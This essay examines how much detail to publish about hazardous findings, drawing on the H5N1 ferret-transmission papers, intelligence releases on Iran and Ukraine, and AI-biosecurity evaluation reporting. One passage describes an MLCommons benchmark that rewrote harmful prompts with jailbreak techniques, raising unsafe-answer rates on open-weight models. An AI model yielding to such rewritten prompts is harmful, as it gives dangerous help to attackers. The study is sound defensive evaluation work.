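The agencies that assessed Russian interference withheld evidence to protect its sources. In biology, the finding itself can be dangerous. Journals expect authors to describe an experiment in enough detail for others to repeat it, which lets scientists check the result but could also let someone misuse it. In 2011 and 2012, governments, journals and the World Health Organization (WHO) argued over two such papers and never found a way to give the details only to the people who needed them.

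### The advice to redact two bird flu papers

H5N1 is a strain of influenza that spreads easily among birds. People rarely catch it, and those who do nearly always get it from poultry. But Gottron and Shea (2012) told the US Congress in *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks* that it had killed 357 of the 604 people with confirmed infections by May 2012. Scientists did not know whether the virus could evolve to spread through the air between mammals.

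Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin each altered a bird flu virus until it passed between ferrets in separate cages. Flu researchers commonly use ferrets as a stand-in for people. Fouchier sent his paper to the American journal *Science*, and Kawaoka sent his to the British journal *Nature*. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both projects but did not recognize the potential for misuse until the teams submitted their manuscripts.

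In *H5N1* (2014), Susan Ehrlich, a retired judge, recalls that White House security staff saw the papers and raised the alarm. The health department then consulted the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts that included Ehrlich. In December 2011, the board unanimously advised the journals to publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments.

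In a statement reprinted in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013), the members called this an unprecedented recommendation for the life sciences. They thought the basic result was valuable as a warning, because governments could prepare for a virus that might arise naturally. But they judged that the possible harm from publishing the details exceeded the benefits. They also wanted the authors to add passages on the purpose of the research and the laboratory precautions, so the public versions would have contained less evidence and more reassurance than the originals.

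Epstein (2025) points out in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* that the board had no legal authority over publication. Both journals waited voluntarily. According to Scientific American's *Call to Censor Bird Flu Studies Draws Fire*, their editors would not decide whether to cut details from the papers until the government explained how genuine researchers could obtain those details.

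### The reversal of March 2012

The board met again on March 29 and 30, 2012, and considered revised manuscripts, unpublished data on the virus's spread in the wild and a classified security briefing. All 18 voting members now favored publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. They voted 12–6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific corrections.

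NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the majority's reasons. The majority thought neither revised paper would enable misuse in the near term, because neither appeared to describe a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. One researcher had clarified that his altered virus killed ferrets only when it was put directly into their airways. The majority also thought that knowing the genetic changes might help health officials watch for dangerous strains. They worried that other countries would stop cooperating if the United States seemed to be hiding information about a disease that threatened them.

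The six dissenters reached the opposite conclusion about Fouchier's revised paper. They thought his virus did spread through the air and appeared as harmful as its parent strain, so the paper would directly help someone misuse it. They also doubted the benefits. Natural viruses might evolve along other paths, so a list of laboratory mutations could distract health officials from more important ones, and existing surveillance was too slow to catch a highly transmissible strain before it spread.

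Even the majority recommended that Fouchier leave out any additional information that would let someone build a virus with both properties. Both sides therefore opposed publishing enough information to build such a virus, but they disagreed about whether the paper already did so.

Michael Osterholm, one of the six, complained in a leaked letter that NIH officials had designed the meeting to produce a reversal. CIDRAP News' *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012) summarizes his objections (Osterholm directs the center that publishes CIDRAP News). He objected that the experts who advised on how easily others could repeat the work did similar research themselves, so the board's decision would affect them. He also objected that nobody from frontline H5N1 surveillance had tested the claim that the details would help surveillance. He called the security briefing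 one of the most "incomplete" he had ever heard.

Amy Patterson of the NIH rejected the charge, according to CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012). She replied that Osterholm had received the draft agenda and made no comment, that officials with surveillance experience had attended, and that many members had found the briefing helpful. Her reply weakens the claim that officials rigged the agenda. It does not fully answer the complaint about experts with a stake in the outcome, because she pointed to the board's own expertise rather than to a specialist with no stake. Outsiders cannot judge the dispute over the briefing because the briefing remains secret.

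Osterholm also noticed that a board voting on one paper at a time may clear each because it adds only a little to the previous one, and eventually allow the publication of information it would have refused to release all at once. At the meeting, Fouchier had mentioned a further result that was not in the manuscript.

The board's written reasons may not fully explain the reversal. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist on the board, recalled in GBH's *Bird Flu Studies Mired in Export Control Law Limbo* (2012) that officials had first led members to expect a system for sharing the details with people who needed them. In March, they told the board that this would not be possible, which seemed to leave a choice between publishing everything and publishing nothing. Gottron and Shea observe that the board did not say how much weight it gave each factor. The vote therefore doesn't show how many members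 had come to think the details were safe, and how many still thought them dangerous but preferred full publication to none.

*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May 2012, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. Ehrlich, who had voted against releasing the Fouchier paper, later wrote that the secrecy of the review had led to leaks and false assumptions. Board members could not correct these without breaking confidentiality, and the board's credibility suffered.

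### Why nobody could share the details selectively

The board's original plan resembled a tear line, with a short text for everyone and a fuller one for readers with a need to know. Intelligence agencies can do this because their readers already have security clearances and secure systems. Flu researchers work in universities and health ministries around the world, and US law had no category for information that only some of them could see.

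American policy, set by a 1985 presidential directive, was to leave government-funded basic research unrestricted and to classify it if security required a restriction. Classification would have kept the papers from most of the foreign scientists and health officials the board wanted to reach.

Export controls also made it harder to share the papers with legitimate readers. These controls limit the transfer of technical information as well as goods, and the US rules covered information about H5N1. Basic research is exempt only while researchers share it openly, so the two teams lost the exemption when they agreed to limit distribution. Even showing controlled information to a foreign student at an American university can count as an export. Before the March meeting, officials had to obtain special licenses from the US and Dutch governments so that the international experts could read the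 revised manuscripts. The experts received paper copies and had to return them.

A redacted release could also have damaged an international agreement. Under the WHO's Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, countries supply virus samples and expect a share of the benefits from research on them. Governments might have stopped supplying samples if they could not read the results. In February 2012, a WHO meeting of 22 experts, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, favored full publication at a later date, according to CIDRAP News' *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication* (2012).

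Somebody would also have had to store the details, decide who qualified to see them, punish leaks and deal with later papers that built on the restricted ones. Gottron and Shea thought that enough federal investment might overcome these problems, since the government already vetted researchers who handled certain dangerous pathogens. But the government had not built such a system before the papers arrived, and a few months was too little time to start one.

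The Dutch government saw an export license as the only legal tool it had. Fouchier applied for one under protest and received it in April 2012, but his institution kept contesting the requirement. A court sided with the government in September 2013. According to slides published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2021), an appeals court annulled that ruling in June 2015 because the lower court had not been authorized to give a judgment. This left no standing decision on whether a scientist needs a license to publish.

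The majority and the dissenters had both called for a secure way to share such findings. The editors of *Science* supported an international system, but those of *Nature* said they would no longer consider redacting key details or limiting access to them. US officials instead began to review risky projects before funding them. Epstein explains that under a 2013 framework for H5N1 research, the health department would fund such work only if it expected the results to be widely shared. A project whose findings might later need redaction should therefore not start.

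### A test for marginal uplift

The board's members disagreed partly because they were answering several questions at once. A simpler case shows how to separate them. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, US agencies removed maps and other data from their websites in case terrorists used them. In *Mapping the Risks* (2004), John Baker and colleagues at RAND proposed screening such material with three questions:

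1. **Is the detail useful?** It must help an attacker choose a target or carry out an attack.
2. **Is it available elsewhere?** Removing it achieves little if an attacker can easily get the same information from another source.
3. **What does the public gain from it?** Engineers, emergency services and local residents may all depend on the same map.

Together, the questions measure marginal uplift, which is how much one particular detail would help an attacker. RAND's team identified 629 federal data sets that might be relevant. At most 37 (fewer than 6 percent) looked useful to an attacker, and the team considered none of them critical. At most six (fewer than 1 percent) seemed both useful and hard to replace from other sources. Weighing the loss to the public is the most difficult of the three judgments, and it was necessary only for those few data sets.

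These counts are a good argument against removing whole categories of information because they sound sensitive. The argument is weaker for biology, because a pathogen can spread around the world and even a small uplift may matter, whereas a map of a pipeline can contribute to a serious but local disaster. Screening items one at a time can also miss details that are harmless alone but dangerous in combination. Information should count as "available elsewhere" only if an attacker could get it there with similar effort.

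The biosecurity board (NSABB) later listed its own criteria in *Attributes of Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza H5N1 Research* (2012). It would consider restricting a finding if the altered virus could do substantial harm, the danger was near, countermeasures were inadequate, and misuse would take little further information and only accessible skills and materials. A finding need not meet all four criteria, because one risk might be great enough to outweigh the rest. Unlike RAND's questions, these criteria cover the severity of the harm and the state of the defenses.

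The three questions locate the disagreement over Fouchier's paper but don't settle it. The board was split on usefulness. On availability, Fouchier said his team and Kawaoka's had found some of the same mutations, which he called "a shock", according to CIDRAP News' *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* (2012). If two groups using different methods had found them, others probably could too, though perhaps only laboratories with similar skills. The members also disagreed about the public benefit. The board acknowledged afterward that such assessments depend on "informed but subjective judgments".

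### Two releases that went too far

The United States abandoned its germ-weapons program in 1969 and later declassified many of the program's reports. In January 2002, William Broad of The New York Times reported that federal agencies were still selling hundreds of documents on turning germs into weapons. Anthrax letters had killed five Americans a few months earlier. In February, Broad reported that the government had begun withdrawing more than 6,600 technical documents, mainly on producing biological and chemical weapons.

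Once a military program has closed, a reviewer who checks only whether a report still reveals American military plans will clear it. A reviewer who also checks whether it would help a stranger make a weapon may refuse, however old the report is. The government stopped selling such reports only after some copies had been sold, and it could not recall those. The number of reports withdrawn also suggests that it selected them by subject rather than judging each one. If RAND's findings about maps are any guide, withdrawing reports this way will remove much that would have helped historians but not attackers.

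In March 2006, under pressure from Republicans in Congress, the US government began posting captured Iraqi documents on a public website. Supporters hoped that volunteers would find evidence about Saddam Hussein's weapons that the agencies had missed. That spring, officials removed a report on chemical weapons after United Nations inspectors objected. In November, they closed the site when The New York Times asked about roughly a dozen papers on Iraq's nuclear research before the 1991 Gulf War. Weapons experts told the newspaper that the papers contained technical information not publicly available elsewhere.

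These papers clearly failed the test. The details were useful to an attacker and apparently hard to find. The public also did not need designs to answer the question that had led to the release, because readers could judge whether Iraq had pursued a bomb, and when it stopped, from dates, names, budgets and inspection results. The complaint in the spring had also warned officials that the site contained dangerous material, but they kept posting documents until a newspaper intervened.

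### A withheld toxin sequence

Withholding details can also go wrong. In 2013, scientists at the California Department of Public Health announced a new botulinum toxin, found in bacteria from an infant with botulism. Botulinum toxins are the most poisonous substances known, and doctors treat them with antitoxins that match particular types. In early tests the existing antitoxins did not neutralize this toxin, so the scientists named it type H, the first new type in four decades. They withheld its genetic sequence from their papers because no treatment seemed to be available.

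This decision was reasonable by the marginal-uplift test, given what they believed. But other scientists needed the sequence to compare the toxin with known ones. *Novel Botulinum Neurotoxins* describes later genetic work showing that the toxin was a hybrid of types A and F, and other laboratories found that existing antitoxin did neutralize it. The main reason for withholding the sequence had been largely mistaken, and withholding it had made the error harder to find.

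The discoverers were partly right. Fan, Barash and colleagues, including scientists from the California department, found in *The Novel Clostridial Neurotoxin Produced by Strain IBCA10-7060* (2019) that much of the toxin is immunologically distinct from the known types. Existing antitoxin works less well on it than on ordinary type A, so doctors had some reason for concern, though not the one the name "type H" first suggested.

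A claim that no treatment exists deserves especially careful checking, because it justifies withholding the evidence needed to check it. The discoverers could have sought third-party attestation by asking an independent laboratory to examine the sequence in confidence and publish its opinion. An AI developer is in a similar position if it announces an alarming new ability in a model and calls the test too dangerous to describe.

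### Warnings that give attackers ideas

A publication can omit every method and still create an attention hazard. The best-known evidence is a memo that Ayman al-Zawahiri, later the leader of al-Qaeda, wrote to the group's military chief in April 1999. The journalist Alan Cullison obtained it on a computer in Kabul and described it in The Atlantic in 2004. Al-Zawahiri wrote that the group had become aware of biological and chemical weapons only "when the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly warning that they were easy to make.

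The memo is rare direct testimony from someone whom public warnings had influenced. Still, it is one man's account, in a letter meant to persuade a colleague to support a new project. He might have found the idea elsewhere, since such weapons had a long and public history. The claim that they were easy to make impressed him, but it turned out to be misleading.

Al-Qaeda recruited people with scientific training and set up laboratory work in Afghanistan, but no public evidence shows that it had a usable biological weapon before the invasion of 2001 disrupted the project. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, trained scientists and years to work, but its attempts at biological attacks caused no known deaths. It later killed 13 people with a nerve agent on the Tokyo subway. The FBI concluded that the American anthrax letters of 2001 came from a scientist at an Army biodefense laboratory,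 who already had the skills that the two groups lacked.

This record suggests that would-be attackers have lacked skill more than ideas, so attention hazards have often led to wasted effort rather than attacks. However, a presidential commission reported in 2005 that al-Qaeda's biological work had been further along than US intelligence had believed before the war in Afghanistan. Failures from the 1990s will also stop being a good guide if AI models can supply some of the missing skill. A public warning about a model's abilities would then reach people who could more easily carry out the idea with that model's help.

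Authors can reduce the hazard by choosing what to emphasize. A developer can report that a model gave novices meaningful help with a biological task, and give the size of the trial, without ranking the possible weapons or calling any of them easy. Conspicuous attempts to suppress findings can backfire. The proposal to redact the two H5N1 papers set off a worldwide controversy that made far more people aware of the experiments.

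### The Frontier Model Forum's three tiers

AI developers have tried to sort such details in advance. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include leading AI companies, sets out three levels of disclosure in the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*. Some items can change level depending on what the evaluators find:

| Level | Items that normally stay at this level | Items that can move with the result |
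|---|---|---|
| Public | Research question; field of biology; outline of the methods; full methods and results for public benchmarks; participants' backgrounds; limitations | Models tested; sample tasks; method of analysis; main findings |
| Trusted networks, such as governments, selected researchers and other developers | In-depth methods | Full descriptions of how an attack might unfold; detailed analysis; techniques for enhancing the model |
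| Private, for those who must act on the information | Training data; private data sets | Specific vulnerabilities of a model |

How widely to share an item can change for eight of the 18 items. For example, naming the tested model is good practice when the results are unremarkable. But if the evaluators find that one unreleased model has a serious and exploitable weakness, the Forum advises withholding the name, because attackers would learn from it which model to seek out. In other cases, a developer might disclose a vulnerability more widely after repairing it, or after a fixed period such as 12 months.

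Even the items in the middle column are somewhat flexible. Developers should normally name the branch of biology, but the Forum accepts that some may want to keep it private to avoid an attention hazard.

The Forum reports a view among some experts that developers should disclose more when they claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Outsiders can then check whether the test was hard enough, and there is less dangerous information to reveal. If a model has crossed a capability threshold, developers may publish little more than the overall level of risk. The reasoning is sound, but readers would see the most evidence about the least dangerous models. A change in the amount published would also be informative. If a company gave sample tasks and detailed scores for four models but only a rating for the fifth, readers would guess that the fifth had crossed a threshold.

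The Forum's tiers conflict in places with the STREAM standard, under which a model report should describe the elicitation techniques. The Forum puts these in the trusted tier, while noting that many experts would publish them. As a compromise, it would give the public a general description, such as the hours spent and the broad kind of method. Readers could then recognize a halfhearted test without learning how to run a better one. Like STREAM, the Forum recommends publishing a sample question, with redactions if necessary.

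The H5N1 board wanted an arrangement like the trusted tier but could not get one. Companies that already have agreements with evaluators and government bodies may find such a tier easier to set up. Export rules may still apply, though, because the exemption for openly shared research does not cover information shared only with selected readers. The tier also includes other developers, so a company's competitors may learn more about a model's dangers than the people exposed to them.

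The tiers are voluntary, separate from any legal grounds for redaction, and written by an industry group whose members have trade secrets to protect. The Forum cites both misuse and proprietary concerns as reasons to keep training data private. It does not explain who would settle a dispute about which tier a result belongs in. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes a four-level disclosure ladder and a procedure for ruling on disputed information hazards. In a pilot review of ten AI alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited independent verification of its main claim, so restricting details further would worsen an existing weakness in verification.

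### Pooling results

Evaluators can also publish accurate numbers that are too coarse to guide an attack. MLCommons, a consortium that builds AI benchmarks, did this in a study of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, 2026) tested eight models whose weights anyone can download. They used 24 basic prompts in each of 11 categories of harm, then rewrote the prompts with known jailbreak techniques. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08 percent with the basic prompts to 18.65 percent with the rewritten ones.

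The researchers published each model's overall result and the average result for each category of harm across all eight models. They withheld each model's results by category, which would show how often a named model gave unsafe answers about, say, indiscriminate weapons. They also withheld the exact prompts and the identity of the attacks.

Suppose that seven models each give unsafe answers about weapons 5 percent of the time and an eighth does so 61 percent of the time. If a report publishes only the average, 12 percent, the public learns that the problem exists, but an attacker does not learn which model to download. A hospital choosing among the eight also does not learn which one to avoid.

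Maple and colleagues treated every release as irreversible and judged it by its worst realistic harm, but they also considered its benefit to particular readers. For weapons, they expect never to publish anything more detailed than the pooled figure, because the worst outcome would be catastrophic and specialized knowledge is one of the main barriers to it. They examined child sexual exploitation just as closely, but they expect to publish results for individual models in future because child-safety experts told them these would help organizations that respond to such abuse.

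They also held back results in this release because they required a margin of error for sensitive results about a named model, and their automated grading was not yet reliable enough to supply one. For most categories, then, a reader should not take the missing figures as a sign of danger.

Pooling can fail to hide a model's score if readers can work it out by comparing releases. If the average for the eight models is 12 percent, and a new edition adds a ninth model and reports 14 percent, the ninth must have scored 30 percent (9 × 14 − 8 × 12), provided the other scores have not changed. This is an example of the mosaic problem. A publisher has to compare each new average with the earlier ones before releasing it.

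### Publishing after a repair

For software flaws, delayed publication is often better than permanent secrecy. A researcher who finds a flaw usually reports it privately to the program's maintainers, waits for a fix and then publishes the details. Other researchers can then check the finding and learn from it, while users who have installed the fix are no longer exposed. Many researchers also set a deadline, commonly 90 days, so that maintainers cannot keep a flaw secret indefinitely by not fixing it.

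AI has strained this arrangement by finding flaws faster than people can repair them. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its models have found. The security firm VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed, about 4 percent of the total, and another 4,866 reported to maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Publishing the other flaws on a strict deadline would expose many users, but waiting for every repair could keep most of the evidence private for years. In the meantime, publishing the counts shows the size of the backlog without revealing where any of the flaws are.

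A software flaw remains dangerous for a while after a fix is released, because some users install updates late and attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program to work out what changed. Details about the flaw become less useful to attackers as more users install the fix.

If a paper explains how to make a virus more dangerous, the closest thing to a software update is a vaccine or treatment. Scientists have to develop and test it, and factories may have to produce enough for billions of people. It may also fail against a related virus made by the same method. NSABB suggested delaying publication of some findings until countermeasures were effective and widely available, but for many pathogens that could mean waiting indefinitely. The discoverers of the type H toxin delayed publishing details for the same reason, which left other scientists without the evidence that an existing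 treatment worked.

A company that runs a model on its own computers can block a jailbreak for every user, check that it doesn't work on other companies' models, and then describe it publicly. Nobody can do this for downloaded models, because the developer cannot change the copies that people already have. Even after a jailbreak is blocked, the information it revealed may be unsafe to publish. If a prompt made a model describe a hazardous laboratory procedure, the company could publish the prompt once it no longer worked, but it would still have to withhold the procedure.

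## Who decides what is released, and when

One reason to delay publication is to wait for a software fix. Governments also time their releases for political and diplomatic reasons, and they choose which passages to release. These choices can mislead readers even if every published sentence is true, because readers may mistake a statement about one part of a weapons program for a conclusion about the whole program.

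### The 2007 estimate on Iran

In 2007, the United States was trying to stop Iran from enriching uranium, which can fuel a power station or, if enriched much further, a bomb. Two years earlier, the US intelligence agencies had judged with high confidence that Iran was determined to develop nuclear weapons, and American officials had relied on that judgment when they sought support abroad. Congress then required a new National Intelligence Estimate. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2007), Congress also asked for an unclassified summary, as far as was possible while protecting sources.

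By June 2007, the agencies had a draft that largely repeated their 2005 judgments. New intelligence then arrived, and analysts spent months checking whether Iran had planted it. The finished estimate was 140 pages long and had 1,500 source notes (Treverton, 2013, *CIA Support to Policymakers*).

In a memo of October 24, Mike McConnell, the Director of National Intelligence, made it his policy that the key judgments of intelligence estimates "should not be declassified". His main reason, quoted in *DNI Discourages Declassification of Intel Estimates* (Aftergood, 2007), was that analysts who expected publication might "adopt less bold approaches". Robert Jervis, a political scientist who advised the CIA on declassification, agreed that such analysts would find it hard not to imagine each sentence in The New York Times. Michael Tanji, who had contributed to several estimates, replied that public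 opinion was not a factor in the work.

On November 27, the agency heads met and explicitly decided to keep the whole estimate secret, so the text they approved was for senior officials who already knew the subject. Rules adopted after the Iraq failure required them to draw attention to changed judgments, so they put the biggest change first, their high-confidence judgment that "in fall 2003, Tehran halted its nuclear weapons program".

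Intelligence officials briefed President George W. Bush the next day and sent the estimate to Congress on Saturday, December 1. That weekend, Bush decided to declassify the key judgments, which became public on Monday, 40 days after McConnell's memo.

Officials gave several reasons for the reversal. In *Statement by the Principal Deputy Director of National Intelligence* (2007), McConnell's deputy, Donald Kerr, wrote that the agencies had often spoken publicly about their 2005 assessment and needed to correct the record. Stephen Hadley, the national security adviser, expected members of Congress to compare the two estimates and accuse the administration of withholding information. Vice President Dick Cheney thought the news would get out anyway because "everything leaks." Kerr's reason would have justified publication even if a leak had been unlikely.

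Kerr did not say who had made the decision. Thomas Fingar, who chaired the council that produced the estimate, later disclosed that the White House had ordered the release but "declined to take responsibility" for it, as Arms Control Wonk's *Fingar on the 2007 Iran NIE* (2009) reports.

By then, nobody could safely rewrite the text for a wider audience, because members of Congress had the classified version and would have accused the administration of manipulation, as critics had over the 2002 White Paper. Hadley recalled only trivial edits, like changing "happy" to "glad". In Iran Watch's *Media Roundtable with National Intelligence Director Mike McConnell (Excerpts)* (2009), McConnell describes himself as "trapped".

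### What the agencies meant by "program"

In a footnote to the National Intelligence Council's *Iran* (2007), the agencies defined "program" as work on designing and building a weapon, plus covert uranium conversion and enrichment. They expressly excluded Iran's declared enrichment, which was the main target of American policy.

| Part of Iran's effort | What US intelligence officials believed | Within the definition? |
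|---|---|---|
| Designing and building a weapon | Halted in 2003 | Yes |
| Covert uranium conversion and enrichment | Probably halted in 2003 | Yes |
| Declared enrichment | Continuing, with new centrifuges at Natanz | No |
| Long-range missiles | Still under development | No |

Declared enrichment mattered so much because producing the uranium takes longer than designing the warhead. Suppose Iran needed five more years to make enough highly enriched uranium and two years to finish a design. It could leave the design untouched for three years and still have a bomb on the same date. So the agencies did not push back their forecast that Iran would probably be able to make enough uranium for a weapon between 2010 and 2015.

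The opening words also expressed more confidence than some of the agencies had. The Department of Energy and the National Intelligence Council had only moderate confidence that Iran had halted its entire weapons program, and they said so a few lines further down. The second half of the opening sentence added that Iran was at least keeping open the option of developing a weapon. A careful reader could find all this on one page, but the key judgments never explained that the supply of uranium would determine how quickly Iran could develop a weapon. Treverton considers this omission their clearest failing.

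### Judgments on the release

Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, called the estimate a "great victory". Bush later wrote that European, Russian and Chinese support for new sanctions had faded. The release therefore weakened the international pressure that the agencies had concluded was the main reason Iran halted its weapons work.

Critics focused on the first sentence. James Schlesinger, a former CIA director quoted in The Washington Times (2015), complained that the agencies had hidden their crucial decision in a footnote. John Bolton, a former ambassador to the United Nations, asked why the sentence came first if it was not the most important point. Phillips (2008), in *The Iran National Intelligence Estimate*, objected that the government had published the conclusions without the evidence, so outsiders could not tell why the agencies had changed their minds.

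Some critics suspected that intelligence officials had written the sentence to prevent a war. Those officials had decided to keep the estimate secret, which makes this less likely but does not rule it out, since they knew that Congress would read the classified version. Fingar says the estimate was meant to tell policymakers that they had little time but might have a diplomatic option. He was mystified that anyone took it to mean Iran's nuclear work was no longer a major problem.

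McConnell stood by the conclusions but accepted much of the criticism of the wording. According to The Washington Times (2008), he told a Senate panel in 2008 that, given another chance, he would be "very specific in how I described what was canceled and what continued". A year later he told reporters that the mistake was his. He said he would have begun by explaining that a nuclear weapon requires fissile material, a warhead and a delivery system, and that Iran had stopped work only on the warhead. This correction was incomplete, because the footnote had also covered secret enrichment.

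The people involved drew different lessons. In a later essay, *2007 Iran Nuclear NIE*, Fingar agrees with Bush that the United States had to tell the world its judgments had changed. But he notes that most commentators had seen only three of the estimate's 140 pages, and he thinks the affair strengthens the case for delaying the release of most assessments. Treverton advises analysts to assume that key judgments will become public and to include enough context for outsiders to understand them. His advice is safer because analysts control their wording, while a president or a leaker can overturn a policy of secrecy in a weekend. The episode also complicates the argument between Jervis and Tanji. Analysts who did not expect newspaper readers to see their work wrote a bold sentence, as McConnell had hoped, and those readers misunderstood it.

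The judgment has held up better than the way it was presented. In 2011, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reported signs that some weapons-related work had continued after 2003, and critics took this as a refutation. In its final assessment of December 2015, the IAEA concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort before the end of 2003 and that only some activities took place afterward. It found that none of the work had gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies and the acquisition of some relevant skills. This fits the claim that Iran halted an organized program, but it fits less well with the belief that all relevant work had stopped. Olli Heinonen, a former deputy director of the IAEA, had argued a few months before that assessment that the American definition was too narrow.

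### Disclosures before the invasion of Ukraine

The Iran release was written for insiders and only later read by outsiders. In late 2021, the Biden administration instead selected individual findings specifically for the public. US intelligence showed that Russia was preparing to invade Ukraine, but French and German officials doubted this and wanted more proof than the agencies would share. The Taipei Times (2026), drawing on more than 100 interviews, attributes European distrust partly to the intelligence used to justify the invasion of Iraq. According to Huminski (2023), the campaign that followed was primarily meant to persuade allies.

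President Joe Biden made the decision to disclose. According to Jones (2026) in *Out of the Shadows*, a study for the US Army War College, officials from several departments listed what they wanted to publish, and the intelligence agencies told them which items they could release without exposing sources or methods. Policymakers therefore chose the subjects, but the agencies could block the release of particular items. The British government ran a parallel campaign, and its *Kremlin plan to install pro-Russian leadership in Ukraine exposed* named a possible puppet leader.

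| Date | Public claim | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| December 3, 2021 | Russia was planning an offensive on several fronts in early 2022, with up to 175,000 troops | Russia massed about 150,000 troops and invaded on February 24 |
| January 14, 2022 | Russian operatives were in place to fake an attack on Russian speakers in eastern Ukraine | No public proof of this plot |
| January 20 and 22 | Russia was recruiting Ukrainian officials for a takeover and considering Yevhen Murayev, a former member of parliament, as leader | Russia failed to take Kyiv, so nobody learned whom it would have installed |
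| February 3 | Russia planned a fake atrocity video, with actors as mourners | The video described did not appear |
| February 13 | Putin would probably give the order on February 16 | The invasion began eight days after that date |
| February 16 | Russia was adding troops at the border while claiming to withdraw them | The invasion began eight days later |

Russia had the forces in place and did invade, which confirmed the most important claims. Outsiders could also check the troop movements at the time, using satellite photographs sold by private companies, but they had no similar way to check the alleged plots. When a reporter asked for evidence of the fake video, the State Department's spokesman replied that his statement was the declassified information.

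The published claims also made the agencies look better informed than they were. Privately, US officials wrongly expected Kyiv to fall quickly. Jones reports that before the invasion, American analysts had noticed that Moscow had not told its field commanders about the war plans and that many soldiers did not know they were about to fight. This suggested that the attack might go badly, but Jones lists no public disclosure of it. Disclosing it would have done little to convince people that the attack was coming, which was the campaign's purpose.

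Scholars broadly agree that the main political result of the disclosures was a more united Western response to Russia. Riemer (2022), in *Intelligence and the War in Ukraine*, credits them with establishing Russia as the aggressor and helping Western governments unite behind painful sanctions. Jones adds that allies who disputed the analysis still agreed to plan for an invasion. *Public intelligence as a strategic tool* describes research finding that disclosure weakened Russia's justifications and strengthened support for Ukraine but did not prevent the war.

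Riemer doubts that deterrence was ever a realistic aim. A government that intended to fight Russia would have guarded its sources for use in the war, so risking them in public warnings suggested that it would not fight. Jones also thinks that people who blame disclosure for failing to prevent the invasion expect too much of it, since Biden had ruled out sending troops. Some critics complained instead that the warnings pressured Putin into invading. Riemer answers that a leader who was only bluffing could have used the publicity to win concessions, while one already determined to invade did not need pressuring.

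Claims that disclosure disrupted Russian operations rest on weaker evidence. Riemer thinks that exposing the plans for a faked attack and a puppet government probably made Russia cancel or change them. This is plausible, but outsiders can't distinguish a plot abandoned after exposure from one that never existed. A government can therefore claim success even when its prediction is wrong, by crediting the disclosure with stopping the plot. Only records from inside the Russian government could settle most of these cases.

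The harms of disclosure are also hard to see. An adversary learns from each disclosure which organization or person the United States is watching, and a reputation for publishing secrets may discourage future informants. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, worried that public warnings would cause an economic panic, which would hurt his country rather than the governments issuing the warnings.

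### Later release as a check

When officials choose what the public sees first, a fuller release later can show whether they chose fairly. The October 2002 estimate on Iraq reached the public in stages, beginning with the White Paper. In July 2003, four months after the invasion, the White House released parts of the estimate's actual key judgments. The release showed that the State Department's intelligence bureau had called claims about Iraqi attempts to get uranium from Africa "highly dubious". In 2004, the CIA released a copy of the estimate with most pages blank.

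A much fuller copy became public only in early 2015, after a researcher asked the CIA to review its redactions. It showed, for example, that the agencies believed Iraq had probably renovated a vaccine plant to make biological agents but could not determine whether research on such agents had resumed. Reading this in 2002 would have given a legislator a good reason to question the flat statement that Iraq had such weapons, but it was released more than 12 years later, when it was useful mainly to historians.

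Later releases can also show that officials redacted material to avoid embarrassment, which classification rules forbid. In September 2006, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence published two more reports on prewar intelligence about Iraq, with parts blacked out. Democratic senators complained that some of the redactions shielded officials from embarrassment.

Senator Carl Levin spent years seeking the release of a March 2003 CIA cable about a claim, promoted by Vice President Cheney, that one of the September 11 hijackers had met an Iraqi intelligence officer in Prague. In December 2014, Levin made public a passage that the CIA had agreed to declassify. In it, the CIA wrote, a week before the invasion of Iraq, that no US government counterterrorism expert claimed to have evidence that the hijacker had been in Prague. The passage identifies no source, which supports the senators' suspicion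 that the government sometimes withheld conclusions merely because they were awkward, though one case cannot show how common such redactions are.

A later release works best as a check if its date is fixed in advance, because officials then cannot postpone it until everyone concerned has left office. US classification rules set a general limit of 25 years, with exceptions. That may be reasonable for an informant's name, but it would be too long to serve as a check when the findings concern an AI model that its developer will replace within months.

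### Scoring the forecasts

A few famous estimates are a poor guide to an agency's usual accuracy, because people tend to remember the failures. In *Accuracy of Forecasts in Strategic Intelligence* (2014), Mandel and Barnes collected 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports, along with the probability attached to each, and checked them against what happened. The reports were not written to persuade the public, so the sample avoids the selection that makes it hard to generalize from the Ukraine disclosures.

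One common way to score a forecast is the Brier score:

score = (stated probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and a lower score is better. An analyst who gives an event a 90 percent chance scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it does not. The average score over many forecasts depends partly on discrimination, which is how well the analyst separates events that will happen from those that will not. It also depends on calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match the actual frequencies. If a well-calibrated analyst gives each of 100 events an 80 percent chance, about 80 of them should happen.

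The Canadian analysts did very well on both measures. Their main fault was underconfidence: they expressed more doubt than their record justified. For example, an underconfident analyst might give each of 100 events an 80 percent chance and see 92 of them happen. The analysts were more underconfident on difficult forecasts and on those that mattered more to policy. Still, they seldom gave probabilities between 40 and 60 percent, which are the least informative. Senior analysts were better than junior ones at telling which events would happen.

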